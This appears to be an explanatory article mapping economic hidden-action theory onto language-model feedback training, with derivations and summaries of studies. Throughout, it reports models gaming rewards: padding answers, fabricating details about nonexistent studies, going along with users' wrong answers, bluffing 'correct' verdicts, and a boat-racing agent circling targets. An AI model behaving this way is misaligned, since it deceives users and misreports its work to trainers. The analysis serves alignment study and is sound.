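# Principal-agent theory of hidden action as a model of feedback training

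## What is a hidden-action problem, and who plays which part in feedback training?

Principal–agent theory is the part of economics that studies delegation. One party, the principal, wants work done and sets the reward for it, and another, the agent, does the work. In a hidden-action problem, which economists also call moral hazard, the agent's choice affects the result but the principal sees only an imperfect signal of that choice, so the reward has to depend on the signal. Developers who train a language model on ratings of its answers are in a position similar to the principal's. They see each answer and its score, but much less of how the model produced the answer.

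AT&T, the American telephone company, once paid programmers by the number of lines of code they wrote. The programs were longer than necessary, as the economist Canice Prendergast recounted in a 1999 survey of incentives in firms. Presumably the managers wanted working software but couldn't easily tell a needed line from padding, so they paid for something they could count.

Training on ratings can go much the same way. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to raise the score that another model, the rater, gave to their answers. In the setup where length grew most, the average answer went from 218 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 847. Some of the added length was useful, since two stronger models, which stood in for true quality, also scored longer answers a little higher. But the rater's score rose with length about three times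 as steeply as theirs. The researchers built the rater from the stronger models' judgments and used no human ratings, so the experiment shows what optimizing against an imperfect rater can do, but not how human raters would have scored the same answers.

In feedback training, the trainer is the principal, like AT&T, and the model is the agent, like the programmer. The Nobel Prize's *Contract theory* (2016), an introduction for general readers, gives the regulation of future actions as an important reason for drawing up a contract. In the theory of hidden action, "contract" has a narrower meaning, a rule fixed in advance that maps observed signals to payments, such as so many cents a line. The signal on which the reward depends, here the line count or the rater's score, is called the performance measure. A contract satisfies the incentive constraint if the intended action is also the agent's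 best choice under it, and paying by the line failed that condition. Distortion is the gap between what raises the performance measure and what raises the value to the principal.

Hidden action differs from hidden information, or adverse selection, where the agent knows something about itself before the deal that the principal does not. For example, people who expect to fall ill are more likely to buy health insurance, and the insurer cannot identify them when they sign. A customer taking less care of her health once she is insured would be hidden action. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models, with hidden characteristics before contracting and hidden actions after it.

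Hidden action and hidden characteristics often occur together. When the economist Edward Lazear studied a firm that moved from salaries to piece rates, productivity rose by 44%, and about half of the gain came from a change in who worked there. A trainer also faces both problems. Wang and colleagues asked their models about some 300 studies, laws, towns and companies that do not exist. Before any training on scores, one starting model presented invented details as fact in 83% of these probes and another in 95%. Choosing between them is a problem of hidden characteristics. From here on, the subject is hidden action, which concerns how training on scores changes whichever model the trainer starts from.

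### How feedback training works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to each possible answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assignment of probabilities a policy. Feedback training changes the policy in a loop. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a rater or a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

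Wang and colleagues ran 600 steps of this loop, each with 64 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, which comes to just over 300,000 scored answers in a run. Their update rule compares each answer with the other seven to the same prompt. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1,\dots,y_8$ and scores $r_1,\dots,r_8$, the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

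where $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y_i$. The gradient on the right is the change in the parameters that would make that answer more probable. The bracket sets how hard to push, and in which direction. If an answer scores 1.4 while the other seven average 0.6, the push is +0.8; an answer that scores 0.2 against the same average gets −0.4. The only inputs are the text and its score. An answer that earned its score by luck or bluff gets exactly the push that an honest one would get. Wang and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

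Methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments and train the policy against it. Developers use a reward model because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers for every run, but the model only approximates the judgments. On pairs of answers they had not seen, the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained against picked the answer preferred by the source of their training judgments about 80% of the time.

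AI feedback keeps this arrangement but replaces the human judges with another model, as that experiment did. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the judges and the reward model, and scores each answer with an automatic check, such as tests for a program or an answer key for a mathematics problem. A model can be trained with more than one of these methods. Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, three openly published model series, were trained on preferences between answers and then, in a final stage, with verifiable rewards.

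### Matching the parts

The table sets the elements of the economic model beside their counterparts in training.

| Economic model | Feedback training | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The trainer, who chooses the data and the reward | Close |
| Agent | The policy | Close, as a description of behavior |
| Hidden action | How the policy arrived at an answer, and what the answer rests on | Close |
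| Value to the principal | The true quality of the answer | Close |
| Performance measure | The score from a rater, a reward model or an automatic check | Close |
| Contract | The reward function | Close in form |
| Incentive strength | The weight of the score against the KL penalty | Rough |
| Wage | The number that enters the update | Doubtful |
| Cost of effort | Limits on computation or answer length | Doubtful |
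| Option to quit | None | Doubtful |

Wang and colleagues instead treat the policy as a firm, the reward model as its regulator, and true quality as social welfare, which suits their interest in how regulators go wrong. In the principal–agent version, the reward model is a measuring instrument that the trainer uses, and it has no interests of its own.

A wage motivates an employee because they already want money and will keep wanting it. The reward in training is a number in the formula above, and it changes the policy itself, so whether it acts like a payment needs separate treatment.

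The cost of effort is hard to apply to a policy, which may have nothing resembling a dislike of work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle write an AI agent's reward function to prevent shirking. A limit on computation can substitute for the cost of effort. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the agent a finite budget of computation to divide among the many things that make an answer good, so computation used for formatting is unavailable for checking facts. They claim only that a model's behavior looks as if it solved this problem, not that it literally does.

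Scarcity of this kind probably accounts for some bad answers, but it doesn't explain the invented studies and towns well. An honest reply ("I can't verify that this exists") is, if anything, shorter and easier to produce than a page of made-up findings. If a policy learns to write the page, the more likely cause is a rater that scores confident detail above an admission of ignorance.

Standard contracts must also meet a participation constraint: the agent must prefer the contract to walking away. A policy cannot walk away, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that machines and their designers do not bargain over the reward function as people bargain over terms. Adding ten dollars to every wage can decide whether a worker stays, but adding ten points to every score does not change the update above.

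### What the trainer cannot see

The term "hidden action" may seem odd here because the trainer has more access to the policy than any employer has to an employee. The trainer can read every token, run the policy on the same prompt a thousand times, and inspect the parameters.

But the text of an answer does not show whether its claims are true. In the probes about things that do not exist, policies trained against one of the two reward models invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against the other reward model did so in only 17% and 30%, although many of them had also stopped answering ordinary factual questions and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Neither reward model could check facts. When a policy went along with a wrong answer the user had suggested, the reward models scored its reply about the same as one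 that did not go along, while the two stronger models scored it much lower.

The trainer also can't tell from the text whether the policy did the work. A claim that a calculation was double-checked reads the same whether or not any checking took place. Automatic checks are limited too, since a test suite shows whether a program passes those tests but not how it handles other inputs. It is even harder to find out how the policy arrived at the answer. Hadfield and Koh stress that the models underlying today's agents have hundreds of billions of parameters and that nobody can read the models' goals from those parameters. So access to the parameters helps the trainer less than one might expect.

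Much of this is hidden only in the sense that checking it takes effort. Anyone with a search engine can find out in a few minutes whether a cited law exists. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a parallel in human contracts, where both parties may be able to see a fact but can't use it as a contract term because no court could verify it at reasonable cost. In training, there is no court, and the reward comes from a program that requires a score for each of 300,000 answers. A fact that nobody can turn into a score at that scale has no effect on the reward, even if it would be easy to check once.

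### How the idea reached AI

The management scholar Steven Kerr warned about rewarding the wrong behavior in 1975, before most of the mathematics was developed, and a journal reprinted an updated version of his article in 1995. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) opens with the observation that most organisms find out which activities bring rewards and then do those things, "or at least pretend to", often to the near exclusion of everything else. This covers both neglecting unrewarded work and pretending to do rewarded work. AI researchers now use the term reward hacking for raising the measured reward without doing the intended work.

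Economists were building the formal theory in the same decade. Michael Jensen and William Meckling published their account of the firm as a web of principal–agent relations in 1976, and in 1979 Bengt Holmström worked out which signals a contract should use when the principal cannot observe the action. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The long and the short of contracts* (2016), announced that Holmström would share that year's prize in economics with Oliver Hart "for their contributions to contract theory". Holmström's work concerns incentives and risk, while Hart's concerns incomplete contracts, which leave gaps because nobody can foresee everything.

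The theory entered the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, at about the same time. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled a person and a robot who both receive the person's reward, though only the person knows what it is. The principal therefore has the hidden information, whereas usually the agent does. The researchers cited Kerr and the principal–agent literature, but argued that human agents have desires of their own, while misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because designers could program in the right reward if they could write it down.

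Hadfield and Koh argue that we cannot assume a system built to optimize a goal is in fact optimizing it. They cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and others, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

In a 2019 conference paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took up Hart's side of the theory and treated the reward function as an incomplete contract. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the point-scoring targets without ever finishing the race. They also moved some way back toward the economists' picture. A designer and an AI system may share a goal in principle, they wrote, but once the stated reward differs from what people value, each acts to do well by its own reward function, even at the other's expense.

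In March 2026, Wang and Huang returned to Holmström's approach with a model they present as an instance of the one he and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 for agents with several tasks. They derive their results from axioms and leave experiments to future work. Experiments by Wang and colleagues followed in October. That paper describes Wang and Huang's model as a theoretical counterpart to one of its own measures, the share of the gain in score that is not matched by a gain in true quality.

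## How does the standard model of hidden action work?

The standard model has one principal, one agent and one round of work. The agent chooses an effort level $a$ at a cost $c(a)$, and the principal sees only a performance measure $x$, such as a month's sales. Luck also affects $x$, so effort changes only how likely each result is, and $f(x\mid a)$ is the probability density of $x$ when effort is $a$. In the simplest version the principal values $x$ itself, so any trouble comes from luck and not from paying for the wrong thing.

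The principal first offers a contract, written $w(x)$. The agent accepts or refuses, then works, and then both sides see $x$ and the principal pays. The agent ends up with $u(w(x))-c(a)$, where $u$ is the utility of money, and the principal keeps $x-w(x)$. Both agree on the odds and know each other's preferences, so the principal can forecast what the agent will do under any contract. She looks for the payment rule and the effort level that maximize

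$$E[x-w(x)\mid a]$$

subject to two constraints:

$$E[u(w(x))\mid a]-c(a)\;\ge\;\bar U \qquad\text{(participation)}$$

$$E[u(w(x))\mid a]-c(a)\;\ge\;E[u(w(x))\mid a']-c(a')\ \text{ for every other } a' \qquad\text{(incentive)}$$

Here $\bar U$ is what the agent could get elsewhere. Roughly, the participation constraint governs how much the principal pays overall, and the incentive constraint governs how the payment varies with the result. The incentive constraint assumes that the agent finds the action that is best for it. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, a survey for computer scientists, think this is easier to assume of programmed AI agents than of people. However, a language model is trained rather than programmed to maximize something.

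If the principal could see effort, she could drop the incentive constraint and pay a risk-averse agent a flat wage, provided he made the agreed effort. Economists call this outcome the first-best and measure the loss from hidden effort by how far the actual outcome falls short of it.

### Selling the job, and why it may not work

The shortfall can be zero if the agent is neutral to risk, meaning it cares only about average earnings. Suppose success is worth 100 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. Effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The principal can sell the job to the agent for a fee of 70 and let it keep whatever it produces. With effort, the agent expects 80 − 10 − 70 = 0. Without effort, it expects 40 − 70 = −30. So the agent works, and the principal collects 70, which is everything the job is worth after the cost of effort. Harris and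 Raviv (1979) found that the principal gains nothing from monitoring the action of a risk-neutral agent.

However, the agent must be able to lose 70 whenever the job fails, which happens one time in five, and many agents don't have that much money. Under what economists call limited liability, payments can go only from the principal to the agent. Dütting and colleagues make this constraint, not risk aversion, the source of difficulty in their basic model.

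Under limited liability, the principal's best contract pays nothing for failure and a bonus $b$ for success. The agent works only if $0.8b-10\ge 0.4b$, so the bonus must be at least 25. At that bonus the expected payment is $0.8\times 25=20$, while effort costs the agent 10. The other 10 is rent, a gain above what the agent would need to accept the job (taking its outside option as zero). The principal can't recover it, because the agent would stop working if she cut the bonus, and limited liability prevents her from charging a fee.

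The size of the rent depends on how often an idle agent would succeed. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the chances of success with and without effort, the smallest sufficient bonus is $c/(p_H-p_L)$. The rent is $p_L$ times that bonus, which is what an agent would collect on average by idling. If an idle agent succeeded only one time in ten, a bonus of about 14.3 would be enough and the rent would fall to about 1.4.

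Rent also changes which work gets done. Effort adds 0.4 to the chance of success, so if success is worth $V$, effort benefits the two parties together when $V$ exceeds 25. But the principal has to pay 20 on average to get that effort, so it benefits her only when $V$ exceeds 50. When $V$ is between 25 and 50, she pays nothing and the agent makes no effort, although both could in principle gain from the work.

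### Paying an agent who dislikes risk

Most of the classic theory concerns an agent who can bear losses but dislikes risk. An extra dollar matters less to the agent the more it already has, so its marginal utility $u'(w)$ falls as pay rises. Selling the job to the agent would make it bear all the risk, even though it dislikes risk more than the principal does. A flat wage would remove that risk, but also any reason to work.

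Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the best compromise, using an approach that the economist James Mirrlees had introduced a few years earlier. In place of the full incentive constraint he required only that a small change in effort bring the agent no gain. With $f_a$ for the rate at which the density of $x$ changes as effort rises, this condition is

$$\int u(w(x))\,f_a(x\mid a)\,dx=c'(a).$$

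Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier on the participation constraint and $\mu$ the multiplier on this condition. The principal then chooses the payment separately for each result. Raising $w(x)$ slightly costs her $f(x\mid a)$ on average. It also relaxes the participation constraint, which is worth $\lambda u'(w)f$ to her, and changes the incentive to work, which is worth $\mu u'(w)f_a$. At the best contract these balance:

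$$-f+\lambda u'(w)f+\mu u'(w)f_a=0.$$

Dividing by $u'(w)f$ gives Holmström's condition:

$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{f_a(x\mid a)}{f(x\mid a)}.$$

The left side rises with pay, so pay is high where $f_a/f$ is high. That fraction is the proportional increase in the likelihood of the result $x$ when the agent works a little harder. Holmström also proved that $\mu$ is positive, so pay must vary with the result, and the principal does worse than in the first-best.

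A statistician who wanted to infer effort from $x$ would use the same fraction. With only two effort levels, it compares two hypotheses, that the agent worked and that the agent idled. In the earlier example, success is twice as likely if the agent works (0.8 against 0.4), and failure is three times as likely if the agent idles (0.6 against 0.2). The agent gets more than a flat wage for results that favor work and less for results that favor idleness, and the stronger the evidence, the larger the difference.

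This is odd, because the principal has nothing to infer. She designed the contract so that the agent would work, and she knows that it does. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström calls the result quite surprising. I think his 1979 paper explains it better. An extra dollar paid at the result $x$ encourages effort in proportion to $f_a$ and disturbs the sharing of risk in proportion to $f$. The principal should therefore concentrate rewards where $f_a/f$, the encouragement per unit of disturbance, is highest. The same fraction determines whether a second signal is worth adding to the contract, which a later section discusses.

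Holmström's example is a machine repairman. Effort $a$ sets the average time before the machine breaks down, and the actual time $x$ follows an exponential distribution. With utility $2\sqrt{w}$, effort cost $a^2$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the condition gives

$$w(x)=\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac12x\right)^2,$$

and the repairman chooses $a=\tfrac12$. He earns 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time, and 25/16 if it lasts four times the average. If the principal could see effort, she would (for the same $\lambda$) pay a flat 1/4 and ask for twice the effort. The payment curve bends upward here, but this comes from the particular distribution and utility function, and other choices give curves that flatten out or even have two peaks.

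The best contract does not always pay more for a better result. Holmström's lecture gives an example where results cluster around one level in bad times and a higher level in good times. A fairly high result may then be evidence that times were good and the agent was lazy, while a somewhat lower one is evidence that times were bad and the agent worked hard. The best contract in this case pays more for the lower result.

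### When the shortcut is valid

The first-order approach replaces the full incentive constraint with the condition on small changes. This can fail because an agent's payoff may have several peaks. The condition holds wherever the payoff is level, which could be at a minor peak or even a trough, but the agent would choose the highest peak. Holmström wrote in a footnote that he had to leave this question open.

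Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, identified two conditions, usually credited to Mirrlees as well, that together make the step safe. The first is a monotone likelihood ratio: $f_a/f$ rises with $x$, so better results are always stronger evidence of effort, and the best payment never falls as the result improves. The second is convexity. Let $F(x\mid a)$ be the chance that the result falls at or below $x$. Each additional unit of effort must reduce this chance by less than the unit before. If $\bar x$ is the highest possible result and payment rises smoothly, the agent's expected utility from pay is

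$$u(w(\bar x))-\int \frac{d\,u(w(x))}{dx}\,F(x\mid a)\,dx.$$

Under the two conditions, this expression has diminishing returns in $a$. Subtracting a cost that rises at an increasing rate leaves a payoff with a single peak, so the point where the payoff's slope is zero is the agent's best choice.

Convexity is a very demanding condition. Normally distributed noise around the agent's effort violates it, because as effort rises, the chance of missing a high target falls slowly at first and then faster. According to LiCalzi and Spaeter, in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, economists knew of only one nontrivial example that met both conditions before their note added two families of examples. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, objected that the conditions do not work when the principal sees more than one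 relevant statistic, as she does in much of the literature that followed Holmström. The likelihood-ratio formula is a reliable guide to how the best contract uses evidence, but someone therefore still has to check, in a specific problem, that the agent would choose the intended effort.

### The trade-off between risk and incentives

If $x=a+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, no contract satisfies Holmström's condition. Then $f_a/f=(x-a)/\sigma^2$, which falls without limit as $x$ falls. The right side of the condition is therefore negative for low enough $x$, while the left side is always positive.

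Mirrlees showed that the principal can pay a flat wage and impose a terrible punishment for results so bad that a working agent hardly ever produces them. With a variance of 1, a result of −3 is about 33 times as likely from an agent with effort 0 as from one with effort 1, and a result of −6 about 665 times as likely. If the agent's utility has no lower bound, the principal can come as close as she likes to the first-best by making the punishment harsher and rarer. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but he and the economist Paul Milgrom took it as a sign that the model left something out.

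They returned to the same noise with a simpler contract, $w=\alpha x+\beta$. The slope $\alpha$ is the incentive strength and $\beta$ is a fixed payment. Let effort cost $ca^2/2$, and let the agent have exponential utility with constant risk aversion $r$. For such an agent, a normally distributed income is worth its mean minus $r/2$ times its variance. The agent's position is therefore worth

$$\alpha a+\beta-\tfrac12ca^2-\tfrac12r\alpha^2\sigma^2,$$

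and the agent chooses $a=\alpha/c$. The principal expects $(1-\alpha)a-\beta$. The fixed payment only moves money between them and cancels when we add the two, so the principal should choose the slope that maximizes the total:

$$\frac{\alpha}{c}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2c}-\frac{r\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-\alpha)/c=r\alpha\sigma^2$. On the left is the gain from the extra effort that a steeper slope brings, and on the right the cost of the extra risk. Solving for the slope,

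$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+rc\sigma^2}.$$

The table works this out for $c=1$, $r=2$ and an agent whose outside option is worth zero.

| Noise variance σ² | Best incentive strength | Effort | Cost of risk | Fixed payment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

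In the first row the agent pays 0.5 for the job and keeps everything, as in the sale above. As the measure gets noisier, the principal does better with a weaker incentive, even though the agent then makes less effort. At a variance of 0.5, a slope of 1 would double effort compared with the best slope, but it would also raise the cost of risk to 0.5 and reduce the total gain to zero.

Noise affects the best slope only because the agent dislikes risk. With $r=0$, the best slope is 1 however noisy the measure is. The cost parameter $c$ determines how strongly the agent responds, since a one-unit increase in the slope raises effort by $1/c$. When $c$ is large, the agent barely responds, so there is little point in making the agent bear more risk.

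### Why a straight line might be best

So far the straight line is an assumption, and Mirrlees's scheme beats it in the setting of the table. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) gave a reason for the straight line. The agent in this paper works over many periods and can adjust as results come in. For example, a salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target does best to push sales into the next month if the target is already met, or is out of reach near the end of the month. Under a flat commission, one more sale is always worth the same, so the salesperson gains nothing by shifting it.

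In their model the agent makes one sale or none in each period. With exponential utility and an effort cost that acts like a loss of money, past earnings do not change the agent's attitude to the next period. The principal should therefore offer the same bonus every time, which makes total pay a linear function of total sales. In the continuous-time version, the formula above gives the best contract. These results depend on those special assumptions, though Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, obtained similarly manageable contracts without exponential utility by letting the noise in each period come before the action.

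Holmström and Milgrom attributed the result partly to the many ways an agent can exploit a complicated scheme. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, disagreed, arguing that their contract is linear because every period looks the same to the agent. He built a model in which the agent's unknown options make the contract linear. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be others, and she has no idea how likely they are. She judges each contract by the worst that could happen. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability.

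Suppose the principal knows of one action that costs the agent 100 and yields 400 on average, and she offers the agent half of the output. The agent can expect $200-100=100$ from this action, so it will choose another only if that pays at least as well. Its share of the output must then average at least 100, and so must hers, since the shares are equal. In the worst case, the agent takes an effortless shortcut that yields about 200, which leaves her with 100 instead of the 200 she would get from the known action. Carroll proved that no other fixed contract guarantees her more than the best linear one. When there is one known action with cost $c$ and average output $E[y]$ above that cost, the best share to offer the agent is $\sqrt{c/E[y]}$, which is one half here.

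A trainer's position is somewhat similar, since nobody can list in advance everything a policy might do to raise its score. But the guarantee depends on paying the agent a share of the output that the principal values. Rewarding a policy with a share of a rater's score doesn't provide that guarantee, because a shortcut may raise the score and nothing else. The same problem arises when only part of the work is measured. Carroll also warns that his model doesn't suit cases where the agent could benefit greatly from harmful actions, such as stealing the output.

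In Carroll's model, a linear contract is best only among contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that she can guarantee herself a strictly higher payoff by choosing at random between linear contracts whenever the best single one has a positive slope, but only if she believes that randomizing protects her against the actions she doesn't know about.

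## Does a training reward act like a payment?

The standard model assumes that a wage leaves the principal with less money, so she economizes on it, and that the agent wants the wage, so it affects the agent's choice. A training reward doesn't leave the trainer with less money, and researchers disagree about whether the system being trained wants the reward.

For a given prompt, let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. The average reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$, and its gradient is

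$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

Training estimates this sum from a few sampled answers and takes a small step in that direction. The rule for groups of eight answers, given earlier, is one such estimate. Suppose the policy has only two possible answers, A and B, and gives A with probability $h$. If its single parameter is the log-odds of A, $\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$, the gradient reduces to

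$$h(1-h)\,(r_A-r_B).$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the slope is 0.25 when the policy gives both answers equally often, and about 0.01 when it gives A one time in a hundred. The effect of the same reward therefore depends heavily on what the policy already does.

### Comparing the update with a wage

In the earlier bonus example, the principal gave up some worthwhile work to save on rent. A trainer has no such reason to hold back, because she pays no wages and spends no more on a reward of 2,500 than on one of 25.

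*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) models reward as a payment from the principal to the agent. In each state the agent reaches, the principal offers non-negative payments that depend on the outcome. Each payment adds to the agent's reward and comes out of the principal's. In one example, the agent can take an action that costs it 0.8 and gives a good outcome with probability 0.9, or do nothing and get that outcome with probability 0.1. Taken as a single round, the smallest bonus $b$ that makes the agent take the costly action satisfies $0.9b-0.8=0.1b$, so $b=1$. The good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal, and she should pay exactly 1 for it. A trainer who pays nothing for the reward has no reason to limit the bonus to 1.

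Ivanov and colleagues criticize methods that simply adjust agents' rewards, because these methods ignore the cost of the adjustments and assume control over every agent's training. The criticism is fair for the setting they have in mind, where different organizations own the agents, but a developer who trains its own model does have that control.

A fixed payment has no counterpart in training, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected update. In the expected update, the constant is multiplied by $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0$, since probabilities always sum to one. The constant also cancels from $r_A-r_B$ above.

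Noise in a training reward makes each update less reliable, but it doesn't impose a risk that the trainer has to compensate. If the noise is unrelated to the answer, it leaves the expected update unchanged. Suppose answer A is better than B by half a point, and each score carries independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single comparison then points the wrong way about 36% of the time, while the average of 100 comparisons does so about 0.02% of the time. The trainer can therefore reduce the effect of noise by sampling more, which takes more computation, so the argument that risk justifies weak incentives does not carry over. Averaging does not help when a rater makes the same mistake every time, which is a problem of distortion.

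### What stands in for the cost of effort

The closest substitute is the KL penalty. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, write the policy's problem as maximizing the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The solution is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy has the same form as an agent's pay minus its cost of effort, with $1/\beta$ as the incentive strength. However, the trainer chooses the KL penalty, and it depends on how unusual an answer is, not on how much work it takes. With $\beta=1$, the penalty for always giving an answer is 0.11 if the starting policy gives that answer 90% of the time, and 6.9 if it gives it one time in a thousand. A careful proof and an easy bluff incur the same penalty if the starting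 policy produces them equally often.

Because of the penalty, the best reward can also differ from the true value of the answer. In an example from Wang, Lin and colleagues, a model gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With these values as rewards and $\beta=1$, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 0.23, and the user's average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the probability rises to 0.69 and the average value to 1.69.

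They treat this as a game in which whoever provides the reward model moves first and the policy responds. The best reward gives the maximum to answers worth more than a threshold and zero to the rest. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers, which is 1.69 in the example if the maximum is 3. They acknowledge the resemblance to contract design but don't use its tools, and they never count the reward as an expense. They impose the maximum to limit reward hacking, since otherwise the best reward would be infinite.

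To test the idea, they steered existing models during text generation, without retraining them. The results give the method modest support. The shaped reward produced the highest average score in every setting, but the scores came from the same reward models that guided the steering. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones in about two thirds of comparisons.

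A token budget, like the limit on computation in Wang and Huang's model, is a more literal cost. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that chooses both its technology and its effort. Its experiment on mathematics problems paired the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. The principal tried 21 shares of the proceeds over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the theoretical optimum. The agent had already learned to respond as well as it could to each share, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy behaves while still learning.

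Capacity is limited too, because all tasks share the same parameters and an update for one can disturb another. Finally, good outputs may be hard to find. A model that tries to prove a claim may fail and receive no reward, however strong its tendency to try. This can discourage honest work much as a cost of effort would.

### A small step is not a best response

The incentive constraint requires the best of all possible answers, but training does not search all of them. The gradient contains the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$, so an answer that the policy rarely gives has very little influence on it. An answer given once in a million attempts would probably not appear among the 300,000 samples of the length experiment described earlier, and would then play no part in training even if its reward were very high.

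*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best contract can change when the agent learns. The agent has three actions, which cost it 0, 1/6 and 1/2 and succeed with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. Success is worth 1 to the principal. If she pays the agent a fixed share of each success, she can earn at most 1/3 per round, for example with a share of 2/3. If the agent favors whichever action has earned it the most in total so far, she can earn more by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and then nothing.

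An agent that reasoned about the new contract would stop working at once. The learning agent instead drops from the third action to the second, because past earnings still count in the second action's favor, and stays there until the last round. The principal averages 5/12 per round. Her advantage disappears against a more sophisticated type of learner, and it shrinks if she is unsure how many rounds remain. Like this agent's behavior, a policy's behavior during training depends on both earlier and current rewards. But the policy learns only about the answers it samples, whereas the agent in the model keeps a total for every action.

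### When bluffing pays more than trying

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the gap between an incentive constraint and a learning process directly. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no test can prove. The reward pays $b$ for "correct" without checking it and $r$ for a confirmed counterexample. If the model's counterexamples are valid with probability $p$, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$ for certain. An agent with fixed skill should be honest when

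$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

The coding model had $p=0.735$ before reinforcement learning, so if the reward $b$ for a bluff is 1, the reward $r$ for a confirmed counterexample must be more than 1.36. The training update depends on the same comparison, because bluffs score above the average of any group that contains both kinds of answer if $b>pr$.

The experiment had seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles in Datalog, a rule-based language. In these puzzles the model must say whether a fact follows from given rules, and the proofs are two or three levels deep. In two of the four, the model first trained on a reward given only for valid proofs and lists ("sharpened" in the table). This raised $p$. Two other conditions used code, and one rewarded answering school mathematics problems or saying "I don't know". A run "survives" if the model still gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of test items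 where bluffing is possible, and "collapses" if it does so on at most 20%.

| Condition | Success rate $p$ | Runs collapse at $pr/b$ | Runs survive at $pr/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, 3B coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
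| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, even though the researchers fitted no constants to get this threshold. That is a good result for such a simple rule, but most entries come from one or two runs, and the gaps for code are wide.

The rule fails in three ways, all because of changes during training. First, honesty survives in some runs that start with a ratio below 1 because the model improves. In all four runs that started at 0.95 on the depth-2 puzzles, honesty fell at first, but $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. This raised the ratio above 1 before the honest attempts disappeared, and the runs ended 68–85% honest.

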